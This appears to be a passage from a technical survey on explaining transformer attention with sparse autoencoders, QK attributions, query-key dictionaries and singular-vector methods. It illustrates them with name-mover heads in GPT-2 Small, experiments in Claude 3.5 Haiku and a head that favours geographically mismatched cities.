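Attention SAEs can help to explain attention in a later layer, because later heads compute their queries and keys partly from what earlier heads wrote. Kissane and colleagues tried this on the name-completion task. They followed one path, in which S-inhibition head 8.6 moves the output of layer 5 from the second "John" to the last token, where it affects the query of name-mover head 9.9. The part of the attention score that comes from this path is

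score = x · W_OV · W_QK · rᵀ

Here x is the output of attention layer 5, W_OV belongs to head 8.6, W_QK combines the query and key weights of head 9.9, and r is the residual stream at the name that head 9.9 might attend to. Replacing x and r with sums of latents turns the score into a table with one entry per pair:

entry = fᵢ gⱼ (aᵢ · W_OV · W_QK · eⱼᵀ)

The layer 5 latent has activation fᵢ and writes the vector aᵢ to the residual stream. The latent on the key side has activation gⱼ and decoder vector eⱼ. A positive entry means these two latents together make head 9.9 attend more to the name.

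The researchers calculated the table for the second name in the prompt, the one after "and". A handful of entries dominated it. On the query side were four layer 5 latents, including the three that the earlier ablations had picked out. On the key side were two latents that seem to be active on names after "and". The sign of their effect depended on the order of the names:

| Prompt begins | Layer 5 latents indicate | Name after "and" | Effect on attention to that name |
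|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | the repeated name came just before "and" | Mary (correct) | increase |
| "Mary and John" | the repeated name came just after "and" | John (repeated) | decrease |

In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", which fits the second row. In the first row, the same path steers head 9.9 towards "Mary", so an S-inhibition head can also promote the correct name directly.

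The eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while all the entries that involved an error term explained about 15%. This is a good result for so few latents, but some of the variance is presumably the difference between the two kinds of prompt, which a few latents can capture easily. The researchers also didn't ablate the pairs to check their effect on attention, and the path is only one of many that contribute to head 9.9's query. The formula assumes that head 8.6 attends to the second "John", and explaining why it does would need a separate table.

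The method needs a second dictionary, trained on the residual stream, because an attention SAE covers the output of only one attention layer, while head 9.9 computes its keys from everything that earlier layers wrote, including the MLPs. The method applies the weights of head 8.6 directly to the layer 5 latents, so it doesn't need a dictionary for layer 8, where the attention SAE reconstructs activations poorly on this task.

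### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the same idea to whole attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote the residual stream at both positions as a sum of latents, a bias and an error, and multiplied out the score:

score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error

The sum runs over every pair of latents, i at the query position and j at the key position, with decoder vectors dᵢ and dⱼ. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket equals 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The terms add up to the score exactly, as in DFA, but here they explain the attention itself.

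In one prompt, the narrator recalls happy visits to an aunt called Sally, and the next sentence breaks off just after the word "Aunt". The model continues it with "Sally". An attribution with fixed attention weights shows only that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The QK attributions show that the heads attended there because they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

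To test this, the researchers suppressed the latents for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that the other heads otherwise compensate.

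A second case shows how treating attention weights as fixed can hide the important step. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". In both cases, the latents behind the answer received strong input from "banana", and nothing about that input explained why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried it. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and another does so when it doesn't. When the researchers changed only the input to these heads' queries, suppressing a latent for "yellow" and adding one for "red", the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No".

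The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The relevant query latent responds to numbers that go up in steps of five, and the researchers found no clear sign that the model works out the sum and then compares it with 23.

Kamath and colleagues considered using SAEs on attention outputs to follow information from layer to layer. They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead, because the errors of attention-output SAEs accumulated over the layers until error terms dominated the attributions. With residual-stream SAEs, however, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear.

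QK attributions explain the attention score for one pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head can attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. Anyone who looks at only one pair would miss this rule. The attributions for other tokens contain the necessary information, but the researchers have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left open how position affects the scores. In a multiple-choice question, they could show that heads attend to the option marked as correct, but error terms hid how the model had worked out which one was correct.

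### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Another approach is to train SAEs on a head's queries and keys. Farrell did this in a two-week project, described in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, for heads in a two-layer model and in GPT-2 Small. With both vectors written as sums of latents, the score is approximately

score ≈ Σ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · eⱼ) / √d

where dᵢ and eⱼ are decoder vectors from the query and key dictionaries, d is the width of the head, and bias terms are left out.

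In an induction head of the two-layer model, the latents fitted the usual account of induction closely. Query latents typically meant "I am X" and key latents "I follow X". Farrell tested one of them on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", where induction predicts "urs", the next piece of "Dursley":

| Key latents kept at the first "urs" | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
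| All except "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| Only "I follow D" | 0.78 |

One latent accounts for nearly all of the prediction, even though about 100 are active at once in these dictionaries. In a previous-token head of the same model, almost every latent represented one position in the text. For example, the query latent for position 40 matched the key latent for position 39.

The results for GPT-2 Small were weaker. With the reconstructed vectors, head 5.1's attention weight on "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13. Farrell also couldn't find a clear difference between the model's induction heads, whereas latents on concatenated z had pointed to one between heads 5.1 and 5.5. The output dictionary gave the more useful hint in this case, so a dictionary for queries and keys is not automatically better at explaining attention.

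For name-mover head 9.9, the strongest pair joined a key latent for first names with a query latent for texts in which names have already appeared. The same pair was strongest for "Mary" and for both mentions of "John", so it can't explain why the head prefers "Mary". The table by Kissane and colleagues does contain an explanation, because it includes layer 5's information about the order of the names.

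Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that reconstructing queries and keys is the wrong goal because most of their variation affects scores that are too low to matter. If the highest score is 5, for instance, it makes almost no difference whether another token scores −5 or −8. They therefore trained two dictionaries to produce a whole layer's queries and keys from the residual stream, with a loss based mainly on how well these reproduce the attention weights.

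They then built a table M of how much each pair of latents adds to each head's score, and trained a mask to remove the pairs that don't matter:

score = f · (M × mask) · g

Here f and g are the activations of the query and key latents. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 latents on each side and 12 heads, M has about 69 million entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. The reconstructed attention patterns preserved almost all the model's performance, but even removing the patterns does relatively little harm.

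In layer 10, the same pair of latents was the most active for name-mover head 10.0, which raises the scores of names, and copy-suppression head 10.7, which lowers them. A dictionary for attention alone would make these two heads look more alike than they are. The rhyme-matching head and a literal induction head are the opposite case, because they copy in the same way but attend for different reasons. Neither kind of dictionary can therefore replace the other.

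Several query latents matched the same key latent for names, including one that was active on titles that a name should follow. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 Small may have several name movers because there are several reasons to attend to a name.

Between 80% and 95% of the latents in these dictionaries died, possibly because Wynroe and Sharkey didn't use resampling. The live ones were active unusually often, and many latents and pairs had no obvious meaning. One frequently active query latent seemed puzzling until the table showed that it makes several heads attend to the marker at the start of the text, which turns those heads off. The full table grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes, so the method may be hard to apply to larger models.

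Query and key latents can be useful even when nobody has interpreted them. *S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on keys, reused them on queries, and retrieved the passages of a long document that shared latents with a question. Combined with keyword search, this method kept 99.4% of the score Llama-3-8B gets when given the full document. This result suggests that the latents track relevance, but it doesn't explain any particular head.

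### Reading attention from the weights

A head's own weights can also suggest which directions matter, without any dictionary. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use singular value decomposition, which splits W_QK into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. The score between a query token with residual stream r and a key token with residual stream s becomes

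score = Σ (r · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · s)

A term is large only if r has a large component along uₖ and s has a large component along vₖ. There are at most as many terms as the width of the head, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small, so there are far fewer candidates than in a dictionary of thousands of latents.

A theoretical result suggests that these directions are meaningful. Franco and colleagues considered a simplified head that should attend exactly when the query contains one feature and the key contains another. They proved that training leaves the head with a single pair of singular vectors, which point along the two features after a correction for how features are correlated. In a toy model with 20 such pairs of features, every pair lined up with its own singular vectors.

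The features of a real language model aren't known in advance, so the researchers tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few terms should account for most of the attention to a token. The researchers measured each token's score relative to the average of the others, which partly accounts for competition in the softmax. For the heads in the name-completion circuit of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough. The sparsity disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it depends on these particular directions and not just on a few singular values being large.

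The count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative score. Because terms can be negative, it can leave out large ones. Terms of 5, 3 and −4, for example, add up to 4, so the count is one because the first term alone exceeds the total. A low count for each pair of tokens also doesn't mean that the head as a whole is simple. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, matches different latents in each kind of text.

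The decomposition also doesn't show what any direction means. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) had earlier looked for low-dimensional signals that tokens pass to one another through attention, but someone must still interpret them. If a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some features must share directions. Many models add bias terms or rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so no single matrix gives the score. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix in these models.

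Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a known meaning and look for its directions. They compare keys that match the query in some respect with keys that don't:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matches − average of q kᵀ over mismatches

The singular vectors of ΔC show where the head represents that property. Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. For each of five categories, ΔC had a single important direction. Swapping two items' components in these five directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other.

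They also used prompts that place objects in boxes and then ask where one is. Some heads find the box partly by the order in which the objects appeared and partly by the object's identity. Order took two or three dimensions, and identity took nine or ten. Exchanging both parts moved most of the attention to a different box. The researchers could also divide each score into parts for order and identity, plus a remainder that shows how much they haven't explained. However, they must know which feature to look for before they start.

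Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, return to SAE latents but use only weights. They take the decoder vector of every latent in a residual-stream SAE, pass it through the query and key weights of the next layer, and calculate

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The score for latents i and j is the attention score that would result if the query token contained only latent i and the key token only latent j. The softmax is then applied across all latents, as though each were a token. A latent counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its attention to its top ten keys. It counts as a key hub if its top ten queries give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

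Query specialists and key hubs both turned up at every depth in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models studied, and removing them had the expected effects on real text. Across tests, removing a query specialist changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched latent did. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. In most layers of Gemma 2, latents that promote no clear group of words had stronger links to attention than latents that do. Labels based on the words a latent promotes may therefore be least informative for the latents that most strongly direct attention.

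These tests show that a latent affects attention, but not what rule the head follows. Real tokens contain many latents at once, and no text has every latent available as a key. The method also covers only the next layer, although a latent can affect attention in later layers, as the layer 5 latents do in layer 9.

A more drastic option is to change the model to make its attention easier to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning that makes each head attend to only a few tokens while keeping performance close to the original. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces one link in such a model on a prompt about opposites. Latents for "large" and "opposite" on the key side account for the attention, and the heads then turn "large" into "small". This explanation applies only to the fine-tuned model, since the original may have worked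 differently.

Lorsa's units share full-width sets of queries and keys, so explaining where they attend takes the same kind of analysis as for the original heads.

### A head that favours the odd one out

Much about a head can remain unclear even with these tools, as another head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. The tokens it attends to and from most are mainly places, with some people and teams. In one text it attends from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head attends between things that don't belong together.

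A test of the idea used 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were unrelated to the country, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head does this through its queries and keys. With the averages subtracted, the mean cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a positive similarity of 0.17. The head's weights reverse this relation, so a country's own cities get low scores and the head attends to foreign cities instead.

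On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to recognise. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

QK attributions explained part of this. The strongest pair was a query latent for Ivory Coast and a key latent for Zambia, which was active on "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written information about Zambia at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries it was usually higher than 0.08, but the median was only 0.27. A mismatch between countries therefore can't fully explain the original 0.87.
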